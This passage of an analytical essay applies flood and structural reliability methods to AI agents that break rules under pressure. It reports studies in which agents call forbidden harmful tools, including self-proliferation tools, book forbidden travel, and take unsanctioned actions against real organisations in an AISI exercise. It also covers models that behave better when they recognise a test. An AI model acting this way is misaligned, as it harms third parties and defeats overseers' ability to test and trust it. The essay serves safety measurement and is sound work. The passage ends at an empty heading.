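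Few river gauges have run long enough to record a 1,000-year flood, so engineers estimate its size by fitting a curve to the recorded peaks and extending it. Probability theory narrows the choice of curve. Under broad conditions, the largest of many independent readings follows one of three families of curves, whatever distribution the individual readings have. The families differ mainly in how quickly extremes become rare, and 50 peaks are seldom enough to tell them apart.

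The counterpart for an AI agent is the production log, the company's stored record of real sessions. The company could have another language model read each session and score the highest pressure in it. AI developers can collect data much faster than hydrologists, who get one yearly peak to study from each year, because a popular system may run millions of sessions in a week. In ten million scored sessions, about ten will lie above the one-in-a-million pressure level, so the company could find that level without extrapolating.

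The scoring would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose the scoring model gives an extreme score to one ordinary session in 10,000. Ten million sessions would then yield about 1,000 false extremes along with the ten real ones. People could read those transcripts and throw out the false ones, but they would have a much harder time finding an extreme session that the model had scored as ordinary.

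### What growing use does to the load

Suppose a company runs its agent for a million sessions, and later for a billion. The typical session may put no more pressure on the agent than before, but the company now also has to consider the one-in-a-billion session. How much more pressure that session involves than the one-in-a-million session depends on the tail of the distribution.

If the load has an exponential distribution with mean μ, the chance that a session exceeds s is $e^{-s/\mu}$. Setting this chance to 1/N gives the return level for N sessions:

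$$s_N=\mu\ln N$$

For a million sessions this is 13.8 times the mean, and for a billion it is 20.7 times. A Pareto distribution, which economists use for large incomes, behaves very differently. Loads start at a minimum, $s_{\min}$, and the chance of exceeding s is $(s_{\min}/s)^{\alpha}$, where the tail index α measures how fast extremes become rare. The return level is then

$$s_N=s_{\min}\,N^{1/\alpha}$$

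With a tail index of 2, the pressure exceeded on average once in a million sessions is 1,000 times the minimum, and the pressure exceeded once in a billion is about 31,600 times the minimum. The table also includes the lognormal load from the steel beam-column example.

| Sessions | Lognormal, V = 0.25 (multiples of median) | Exponential (multiples of mean) | Pareto, α = 2 (multiples of minimum) |
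|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 3.2 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | 20.7 | 31,600 |

A thousandfold growth in use adds 6.9 means to the return level of an exponential load, which has a light tail, but multiplies that of a Pareto load with α = 2, which has a heavy tail, by almost 32. The tail also affects how far the next record might go. An exponential load that has passed 13.8 means has a one-in-a-million chance of being more than double that, while the Pareto load has a one-in-four chance of being more than double any level it has passed. A company with a light-tailed load could therefore test a little beyond its worst session so far and be covered for a long time, but with a heavy-tailed load the worst session so far is a poor guide to the next one.

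The simple form of the reliability index also can't be used for the Pareto example. At α = 2 the standard deviation is infinite, so the load has no coefficient of variation to put into the formula, but the failure integral can still be evaluated.

The numbers on a pressure scale are arbitrary, so the shape of the scores' tail is too. If one team's scores have a Pareto tail, a second team that takes the logarithms of those scores will get an exponential tail from the same sessions. Both teams would still count the same number of sessions above the highest pressure tested. If one session in a million exceeds that pressure, growth from a million sessions to a billion raises the expected number of such sessions from one to 1,000. The shape of the tail matters in the next step, deciding how much harder to test.

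More copies also make the first failure come sooner, even if the loads stay the same. In the mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), M copies of a system act at once, and an evaluator records a violation as soon as any copy commits one. The chance of a violation at each step is then roughly M times the chance for a single copy. Because the risk in this model grows from step to step, the median time to the first violation falls only by a factor of the square root of M, so 100 copies cut it to a tenth. If the risk were constant, 100 copies would cut it to about a hundredth. The model treats the copies' decisions as independent, but in real systems they may not be.

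### What the logs show so far

Nobody seems to have published a distribution of pressure over real sessions. Several groups have measured something near it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a load record. The company had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most scored low on risk, and only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. But the risk score measures how much harm would follow if something went wrong, not how much pressure the agent was under to do wrong. An agent could move reactive chemicals around a laboratory (average risk score 4.8) with no deadline, or send meeting reminders (1.7) for a frantic manager.

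The scores also lack some of the data that a reliability calculation needs most. Anthropic cannot reliably link the calls that customers' agents make into sessions, so nobody can find the highest score in each session. It publishes averages for groups of similar calls and leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so the published data excludes rare situations. Some of the riskiest groups seemed to be security tests rather than real use.

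One of Anthropic's measurements, the duration of turns in its programming agent Claude Code, does have real units. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and at the peak in January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. An exponential distribution with the same median would put the one-in-1,000 turn at seven and a half minutes, so this tail is much heavier. Two figures are too few to determine how much heavier. A lognormal curve through both points puts the one-in-a-million turn at about 7 hours, while a Pareto curve puts it at about three days. Pressure is a different quantity from duration, but there is no obvious reason to expect its tail to be easier to estimate.

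Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a check of the evidence, 38 percent involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction. An earlier analysis that they cite found objections in 41 percent of turns. These are counts of failures, however, and failure depends on the agent's strength as well as the load on it. The counts would leave out an agent that faced a very tight deadline and kept every rule.

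Users' messages are a better place to look for load. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models, by how the user behaved. In 22.6 percent, the user was vague, contradictory, hostile or otherwise difficult. Impatience and hostility, the categories nearest to pressure, were relatively rare and came mostly in the later turns of long exchanges, which is a reason to score whole sessions and not just their opening requests. However, the categories don't record severity, and 1,000 conversations provide very little evidence about events that occur once in a million conversations.

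Developers can estimate how often a model will fail without scoring pressure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Each conversation is in effect a random draw from the load distribution, so the share of bad replies estimates the failure integral directly. However, it doesn't provide a margin, because it measures how often the model fails under today's mix of pressure, not how close it is to failing under more. The conversations also came from ordinary chat users and excluded business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and programs that call the models directly. Much of the work that agents do falls into those excluded groups.

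### When past sessions mislead

A return level estimated from past records applies to the future only if the distribution of loads stays the same. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity, and climate change has undermined it. Suppose a river wall is just high enough for the 100-year flood and stands for 50 years. In a steady climate, the chance that at least one flood overtops it is 39 percent. If the yearly chance instead rises evenly from 1 to 3 percent over that time, the chance of at least one overtopping is 64 percent.

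Flood engineers can let the parameters of the fitted curve change over time, or they can keep the historical estimate and add an allowance from climate models. Under English planning guidance, for example, developers should raise their estimates of peak river flow by a percentage that depends on the river basin and how far ahead they are planning. Engineers can also build a wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher one later.

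The use of AI agents changes within months, in directions that are hard to predict, and there is no equivalent of a climate model to project it. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by one in 1,000 Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, so a company that watched only typical turns would have missed the change. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks this may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

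People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they are still watching, but the agent can get further before anyone steps in.

New permissions can create loads that do not appear in existing logs. As long as the invoice agent may only draft payments, a supplier gains little by threatening it, and no logged session includes the temptation to send an unsigned payment. If the company later lets the agent send payments, it cannot use years of calm sessions to estimate how often these pressures will arise. Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about their forecasts, which held up across several versions of one family of models. They do not claim that the forecasts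 would hold up after a sudden change in what a model can do.

A hydrologist who suspects drift can use only recent years, but then has fewer peaks to work with. Williams and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the latest traffic might have been better, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Researchers outside the companies have less choice of data. When WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent traffic, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI adds that people who volunteered their chats may have withheld the more sensitive ones.

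A load chosen by an adversary has no stable distribution of this kind, because someone who wants the agent to fail will look for an input that breaks it and keep using that input as long as it works.

### Pressure from the agent's own situation

An AI agent can add to its own load as it works, unlike a river wall, whose load changes with the climate but not because of anything the wall does. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, published in March 2026, traces this pressure to the loop between the agent and its environment, and lists resource shortages, friction such as failing tools, and social inducement such as a user who pleads or gets angry.

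In one of its cases, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning, and a rule forbids air travel. The agent first searches for trains and finds that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It tries again, confirms that nothing else works, and only then books a flight as an "exception". Without the urgent language, the agent reached the same dead end but refused to book a flight. A tester could not have judged how much pressure the agent was under by the final step from the deadline message alone or the dead end alone.

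The testers built that dead end on purpose, as they did in most of the paper's experiments. In a smaller preliminary test, they let the pressure build up by itself, either by stretching a travel-planning task beyond 50 steps or by making its tools fail at random. Agents kept fewer of their constraints in both conditions. This supports the idea of pressure from within the loop, but not conclusively, because agents may also lose track of a rule as the text of a task gets longer. The paper attributes much of the weaker models' misconduct to forgetting.

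In a follow-up, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, express the idea as a ratio:

$$\text{pressure}\;\sim\;\frac{\text{work still required}}{\text{capacity left}}\times\text{social urgency}$$

They offer the ratio as a concept, not something to compute, and the full version passes it through a function for the model's sensitivity, which mixes some of the agent's strength into its load. Still, a simple case shows how the agent's conduct affects the ratio. The invoice agent has 20 invoices, each needs one minute, and 40 minutes remain, so the ratio is 0.5. If the payment system is down for the first 30 minutes, the agent then has 20 minutes of work and 10 minutes left, so the ratio is 2. If nothing breaks but the agent spends two minutes on each invoice, the ratio is 1 from the start.

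The ratio Jiang and colleagues use rises towards infinity only if the remaining work fails to shrink along with the budget. After ten smooth minutes, the invoice agent has 10 minutes of work left and 30 minutes to do it in, so the ratio has fallen to 0.33. The ratio therefore doesn't imply their claim that pressure must rise towards infinity as any budget runs out, even when everything works.

When that does happen, the tail may be very heavy. Suppose some work remains, the capacity left is sometimes close to zero, and no value near zero is much less likely than its neighbours. Halving the remaining capacity then doubles the ratio of work to capacity, and capacity that low or lower occurs half as often. This gives a Pareto tail with an index of 1, so a thousandfold increase in sessions raises the return level a thousandfold.

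Replaying old conversations also tells a company less when a model creates some of its own pressure. In the method of Williams and colleagues, the new model writes one reply to a situation that the old model helped to create, so the replay cannot show whether the new model would have wasted the first half hour or avoided the old one's dead end. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but those were mostly chats. An agent with a budget and a deadline has many more chances to make its own situation worse. A company could test such an agent by recording the parts of the load that come from outside, such as deadlines, breakdowns and suppliers' messages, and running the new agent through them from the beginning.

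### Conditions that testers had not foreseen

People choose the load in a test, yet in the summer of 2026 it still surprised them. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that two testing organisations had found models trying to compromise other parties' systems in July, sometimes successfully. Similar disclosures had come earlier.

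One of the two was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of a security exercise. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

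These figures cannot be used to estimate a failure rate in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, a combination the public does not have. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

The incident is better evidence about the load. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. The testers had put it under heavy pressure without meaning to, so anyone logging what they intended would have recorded an ordinary task. The mistake only partly explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI writes that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the agents'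 behaviour.

The runs were also not independent draws from a distribution. One agent left messages and materials in public places, and agents in later runs found and used them, so the first agent's actions changed the conditions in those runs. A return level calculated as if sessions were independent would not account for this.

AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models. It now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

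## How is the pressure at which a model fails measured?

To measure an AI agent's strength, testers need a task that tempts it, pressure that rises in known steps, and a sign of failure that nobody can dispute. The closest published test is probably *PropensityBench* (November 2025).

### Twelve messages and a tool that never works

Sehwag and colleagues used language models to write 979 work situations, had people review them, and combined each one with six kinds of pressure in turn, making 5,874 scenarios. The situations concern cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", in which an agent copies itself or gathers resources for its own spread. The pressures are a lack of time, a financial loss, a lack of computing resources, a threat to the agent itself, an offer of more power, and a hint that nobody is checking.

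The agent has two tools, and its instructions forbid one of them by name and describe the harm it would do. The agent collects the information the safe tool requires and calls that tool, but it always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the software behind the tool, so it has no reason to keep correcting its own request. The forbidden tool requires no information.

If the agent gives up, or uses twelve turns without calling the forbidden tool, it receives the first of twelve messages, each more pressing than the last. In the time scenarios, the deadline gets closer, the predicted loss grows from under 5 percent of operations to over 95 percent, and the senders rise in rank on a scale from automated notices to board members. After each message, the agent has up to twelve more turns, with the whole conversation still in its context. The run ends when the agent calls the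 forbidden tool or gets through the twelfth message without calling it.

On average, the twelve models tested called the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any message arrived and in 46.9 percent by the end. Misunderstanding the rule did not cause these failures. When the testers asked the models whether the tool was allowed, more than 99 percent of the answers were no.

Individual models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Before the messages began, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar failure rates of 3.6 and 3.7 percent. By level 12, Claude Sonnet 4 had failed in 12.2 percent of scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 77.8 percent. The first and last columns of the table are published scores. The columns between them are approximate, calculated by multiplying each model's final score by the published share of its failures that had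 occurred by that level.

| Percent of runs failed by | No message | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 36.1 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 30.9 | 51.1 | 70.8 | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 58.2 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 |

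### Reading the results as strengths

If strength is the level at which an agent first breaks the rule, a failed run measures it directly, but a run with no failure through level 12 shows only that the agent's strength is above 12. Statisticians call such a run censored, the same term they use for patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends. Nearly 88 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs are censored, compared with 22 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

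The benchmark's "resilience" score averages the failure level over failed runs only, so it leaves out the censored runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 2.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 1.8, which makes Gemini appear more resilient even though it failed more than six times as often. If we count each censored run as a failure at a hypothetical level 13, the lowest level at which it could have failed, the averages become 4.7 for Gemini and 11.6 for Claude. These averages put the two models in a sensible order, but they still treat the level numbers as real quantities, which they are not.

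The usual statistical method keeps both kinds of run. Let F(k) be the chance that the agent has failed by level k. A run that fails at level k contributes the chance of failing between the previous level and that one, and a run that survives contributes the chance of getting past level 12:

$$L=\prod_{\text{failed runs}}\big[F(k_i)-F(k_i-1)\big]\;\times\prod_{\text{surviving runs}}\big[1-F(12)\big]$$

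A failure before any message contributes just F(0). The analyst picks a family of curves for F and finds the member that makes L largest. This makes proper use of the survivors, but it can't show what would have happened to them at higher pressure. Six of the twelve models had failed in fewer than half of their runs by the end. Their median strength, which the engineers' formula requires, therefore lies beyond the last level, and any estimate of it depends entirely on the chosen family of curves.

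For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated median strength depends heavily on which curve is fitted and which points it passes through. A bell curve through the failure rates before the first message and at level 2 has a median of about 8 levels and predicts that 85 percent of runs fail by level 12, but only 12.2 percent did. A bell curve through the first and last columns of the table puts the median at about level 34, but it predicts only half the failures observed by level 4. A lognormal curve through levels 1 and 12 comes closer at level 4, but its median is hundreds of thousands of times level 1.

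These curves fail because most of the misconduct comes early. About 29 percent of the Gemini 2.0 Flash runs that reached level 2 failed there, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those that reached level 12. Claude Sonnet 4's chance of failing at the next step falls from about 4 percent at level 1 to 0.04 percent at level 12. GPT-4o is the exception in the table. After a jump in failures at level 1, between 2 and 6 percent of its remaining runs failed at almost every level, and runs were still failing when the test ended.

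The early cluster has at least three possible explanations. First, the tasks may differ so much that an agent breaks the rule quickly in some and would hardly ever break it in others. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 3.7 percent of the biosecurity scenarios and 21.2 percent of the self-proliferation ones, which fits this explanation. Second, an agent that has already refused eight times may be more likely to refuse again, because its own refusals are part of the text it is continuing. Third, the later messages may add little pressure, even though they are labelled as higher levels. Testers could separate the second explanation from the others by starting fresh runs at level 8 or 12, without the earlier conversation.

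If the first reason is right, a two-part model of strength is more suitable. In a share p of tasks, the agent can break, and its strengths follow some ordinary curve G. In the remaining tasks, it holds throughout the tested range, so F(k) = p·G(k). For Claude Sonnet 4, p would be about 12 percent, and G would be close to 1 by level 4. A team could still put this F into the failure integral, but one mean and one coefficient of variation would describe it badly. The team would also need to estimate p for its own tasks, because an accounts department, for example, has a different mix of tasks from a benchmark.

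### What else rises with the level

An agent at level 8 has read eight pressure messages, but it has also had a longer conversation than an agent at level 1 and has probably seen more errors. The benchmark has no runs in which the tool keeps failing while the messages stay neutral, so its results don't show how much of the rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent the messages caused.

The failing tool may be an important source of pressure. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) changed one condition at a time in seven office-style computing tasks. In one task, the agent must submit a job to a computing cluster before a deadline, and the forbidden shortcut is to use someone else's account. Ten models took a shortcut in only 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent). When the testers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points (about 33 extra cases in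 210 runs). Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. However, two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent, so the result depends on few models and situations.

In *PropensityBench* the safe tool fails from the start, so it would be wrong to use even the 18.6 percent rate for calm sessions. If failing tools count as pressure, as they do in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, the errors are part of the load, but the scale from 0 to 12 leaves them out. A company using these strengths would have to match them with sessions in which its own agent has no working safe tool.

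The evidence on conversation length is mixed. In *MemeEconomy*, agents invest in internet memes over many rounds. Under the "desperation" framing, where they must reach a target to stay in the market, they picked harmful memes more often from the first round, with no clear upward trend afterwards, so a long conversation can't explain the increase. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, found that Anthropic's models misbehaved more when given more irrelevant text, while Meta's misbehaved less and Google's hardly changed.

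Testers can control for length by adding filler, but it is hard to make the filler neutral. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that make audit judgments while someone pushes them towards a different estimate. The testers compared messages that also contained an inducement, such as a career hint, with messages of the same length and form that contained none. The inducement reduced the agents' movement in the pushed direction by 5.8 points on average and made them 41 percentage points more likely to report the matter upwards. An early version of the filler said that a partner in the firm had reviewed the file and found the papers in order, and this harmless remark made the agents yield less.

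Järviniemi and colleagues have a more general remedy, which is to vary everything independently. They chose 12 features of a situation, such as a threat to replace the AI, a conflict of goals, or the amount of irrelevant text, and set each one at random in 11 test environments. With 628,653 samples from 23 models, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{misconduct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{12})}}$$

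Here b sets the rate for each model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Because no two features rise in step, the fit can separate their effects. It measures them in odds, the chance of misconduct divided by the chance of none. The contrast in the figures above is even sharper in odds, since the full course of *PropensityBench* multiplied Claude Sonnet 4's odds of failure by nearly 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by about 90.

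The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning that they changed what the model stood to gain from misconduct. The other six explained about as much of the behaviour. If that holds more widely, a pressure scale built only from incentives and threats would leave out about half of what affects behaviour. The regression adds up the features' separate contributions, so it could miss the effect of a combination like the urgency and the dead end that together led the travel agent to book a forbidden flight.

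### The name of the tool

*PropensityBench* normally gives forbidden tools names that make the danger obvious. One name, for example, mentions forcing an escalation of privileges to read a log. A second round used harmless names, and this one became something like "enable direct log access". The average final failure rate rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

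In that second round, o4-mini failed about 33 percent of all scenarios before the first pressure message. That was more than half of its failures in the round, and twice the share it failed with the alarming name after all twelve messages. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 also failed more scenarios before any pressure with the new name (about 21 and 17 percent) than after all twelve messages with the alarming one (12.2 and 10.5 percent). For these three models, which had the lowest failure rates in the main test, changing a few words in a tool's name raised failures more than the entire pressure scale did. The new name made almost no difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which failed under pressure anyway.

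It isn't obvious which name gives the true strength. The harmless names are probably closer to those in real software, because programmers seldom give a tool a name that describes a crime. The invoice agent's payment tool would be called something like "send payment", whether or not a manager had signed.

Engineers would treat this doubt as one more ratio, like those that the bureau multiplied to get the strength of a steel beam. For an AI agent it is the strength in service divided by the strength in the test, with a scatter of its own. If its logarithm has a standard deviation $\sigma_M$, the required margin becomes

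$$\frac{\tilde R}{\tilde S}=e^{\beta\sqrt{\sigma_{\ln R}^2+\sigma_{\ln S}^2+\sigma_M^2}}$$

If $\sigma_M$ were 0.3, a made-up value for illustration, the ratio of 2.37 for steel and floor loads would rise to about 3.5. The results for o4-mini suggest that the real $\sigma_M$ could be far larger. The new name affected that model more than any number of steps on the twelve-level scale did, so the scale can't measure the difference.

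A company can easily remove some of this uncertainty by testing the agent with the exact tool names and instructions that the company uses. It can't know how the next supplier will word a threat, so it should vary that wording in the tests and count the resulting spread as part of the scatter in strength.

The way testers write their scenarios also affects the result. Järviniemi and colleagues report that their first versions typically produced no misconduct, and that they had to revise them until some appeared. To keep the comparison between conditions fair, they tried each revision on randomly chosen conditions and models, and they focus on how much a feature changes the rate of misconduct. This is sensible for finding causes, but the failure integral needs the rate itself, and scenarios tuned to produce failures are likely to give a rate that is too high for ordinary use.

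### Newer models, fewer steps

All twelve models in *PropensityBench* date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by newer ones. The public leaderboard of Sehwag and colleagues lists the same twelve, with a last-updated date of November 2025. There seem to be no results at graded pressure levels for models deployed in late 2026. Tests from 2026 cover somewhat newer models, but they mostly compare behavior with and without pressure, with no levels in between.

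Petrova and Burden ran the broadest tests, covering 904 scenarios and 24 models. Pass rates ranged from 42.8 percent for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5.2 at 87.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at 70.9. Many scenarios contain follow-up messages that the model receives only if it has already begun to give way. This saves effort, but in engineers' terms it censors the strongest models at the lowest load. A model that resists the opening message never receives the harder follow-ups, so its pass doesn't show how it would have responded to them.

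In *MemeEconomy*, the share of rounds in which models chose harmful memes rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points under desperation (95 percent interval 10.4 to 19.3). GPT-5.1 went from 39 percent under normal conditions to 61 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30 to 44 percent. The pressure came mainly from the rule that a failing agent leaves the market, and less from the threatening language and the reward.

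Jiang and colleagues compared older models under low and high pressure. GPT-4o's score for keeping safety rules fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its score for completing tasks rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Anyone who monitors an agent by its output may therefore think it has improved when it has started to break rules.

Two conditions give only two points on a fragility curve. A team that wanted strength data for a current model would have to repeat the stepwise test itself, preferably with fresh runs at each level and a set of runs with neutral messages.

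### When the specimen recognises the laboratory

A steel beam behaves the same way in a testing machine and in a building, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested, because it was trained on a great deal of text about AI, including published tests of AI models. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. (*PropensityBench* uses the label "Evaluation Awareness" for something else, the pressure from messages saying that few people are checking.) If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test can overstate how much pressure the model withstands in use.

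Testers can greatly underestimate an agent's rate of misconduct if it recognises some of the tests. Suppose it recognises the test in a fraction a of runs and never misbehaves in those, while in the other runs it misbehaves at the rate q, as it would in real use. The testers then observe a rate of (1 − a)·q. If they see misconduct in 3 percent of runs and a is 40 percent, the real rate is 5 percent. If a is 90 percent, the real rate is 30 percent, ten times what they saw. More runs would not correct the error, because the agent would still recognise the test in the same share of them.

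The most recent systematic figures come from Järviniemi and colleagues, published in April 2026. They searched models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, using only models whose reasoning they could read consistently. The Claude 4.5 models, the most recent Claude models at the time, made such remarks most often, and AISI warns that this complicates their results. Goal conflicts and threats, which the scenarios often discussed over several paragraphs, at most doubled the odds of a remark, which would raise the share of runs with one from about a third to a half. The effect was smaller than the researchers expected, but stronger pressure still makes a scenario look more like a test, so the measurements may be least reliable at the high loads that contribute most to the risk.

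A model's reasoning also does not reliably show what the model has recognised. In *MemeEconomy*, models called 88 percent of a set of memes harmful when they judged each one by itself, but mentioned harm for only 53 percent when they chose among the same memes under pressure. A model that can leave out a danger it easily identifies in another setting can presumably also leave out a suspicion that someone is testing it.

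Testers can make an agent less likely to recognize a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid dramatic threats of replacement in their baseline tasks and put the temptation in ordinary files, such as logs, schedules and policy documents, which the agent comes across while working. This realism may partly explain the low rate of misconduct they found, but the tasks, models and pressures also differ from those in other tests, so the rates are not directly comparable. An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test, as may have happened in AISI's security exercise.

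### A new version is a new specimen

Old tests of a grade of steel stay useful because steelmakers can sell the same grade for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and the replacement may have a very different fragility curve. Before any pressure message, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about ten times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash. By level 12, the newer model failed 68.0 percent of the time and the older one 77.8 percent. The two curves cross, so neither version is stronger at every pressure, and a test without pressure would have misled a buyer about how both compare under pressure.

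Later versions often do better. In Petrova and Burden's tests, the pass rate rose from 79.9 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90.0 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 62.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.9 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But Mistral Large 3 passed fewer scenarios (42.8 percent) than the smaller Mistral Medium 3.1 (49.1 percent). General ability isn't a safe substitute for a new test either. Across the twelve models in *PropensityBench*, it had almost no correlation with conduct under pressure (0.10), though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

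A measure that helps one model resist pressure may not help another. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same set of stored memories, including records of how an agent had resisted pressure. The memories improved the conduct of Google's Gemma by 6.7 percentage points when a message was urgent and by 10 points when someone argued that the rule didn't apply. The other two models, GLM and DeepSeek, showed no significant improvement under any kind of pressure. Each comparison used only 120 runs, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, a company that had relied on such memories with Gemma could not assume that they would protect it after it switched to another model.

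The drawback of repeating the old test on the new version is that developers may have trained the new version on text that includes published tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found slight evidence of this. Many alignment tests ask a model to write its reasoning between markers with a particular label, and the most capable models behaved slightly differently when that label appeared, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with tests. A team can avoid the problem by writing new scenarios for every version, but then it can't compare the new results with the old ones. To compare the versions, the team can run the old one on the new scenarios too, as long as it is still available.

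## Can rare failures be forecast from tests of practical size?

A company that retests its agent with every new version may run only a few thousand test sessions each time, while the agent handles millions of sessions in use. An agent that breaks no rules in testing may still break one in use, and simple arithmetic shows how often.

Suppose the agent fails in each session with the same unknown probability p, independently of other sessions. The chance that n sessions pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

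$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after 3,000 sessions without a failure, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 sessions. The team can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean almost 1,000 unsigned payments over a million sessions. The rule also assumes that the test sessions are drawn independently from real use, so it doesn't apply to repeated runs of the same few scenarios.

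### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 apply this arithmetic to life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers with a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

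*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why regulators might require a critical aircraft system to average no more than one failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend line and extended it to the reliability that a flight would need. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system.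 Its estimated average time to failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Returns diminish because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones cause failures too rarely to be found quickly.

An invoice agent is easier to test than a flight computer, which takes ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that receives one input a month in 16 days. An agent's sessions take longer than that, but a company can run thousands of them at once. The company also has to decide whether each run was acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They write that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible, and that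 other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judgments of right and wrong can be trusted.

A remark in their 1993 paper challenges the idea of an alignment margin. They write that software failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events, "rather than from excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". They add that nobody knew how to describe the stress of a program's environment well enough to relate one environment to another, which a pressure scale would have to do. Language models seem to fail partly like beams, which break under too much load, and partly like ordinary programs. Most models in the *PropensityBench* tests failed much more often as pressure rose, but the travel agent that booked a forbidden flight did so only when urgent language and a dead end occurred together.

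### What prior belief can add

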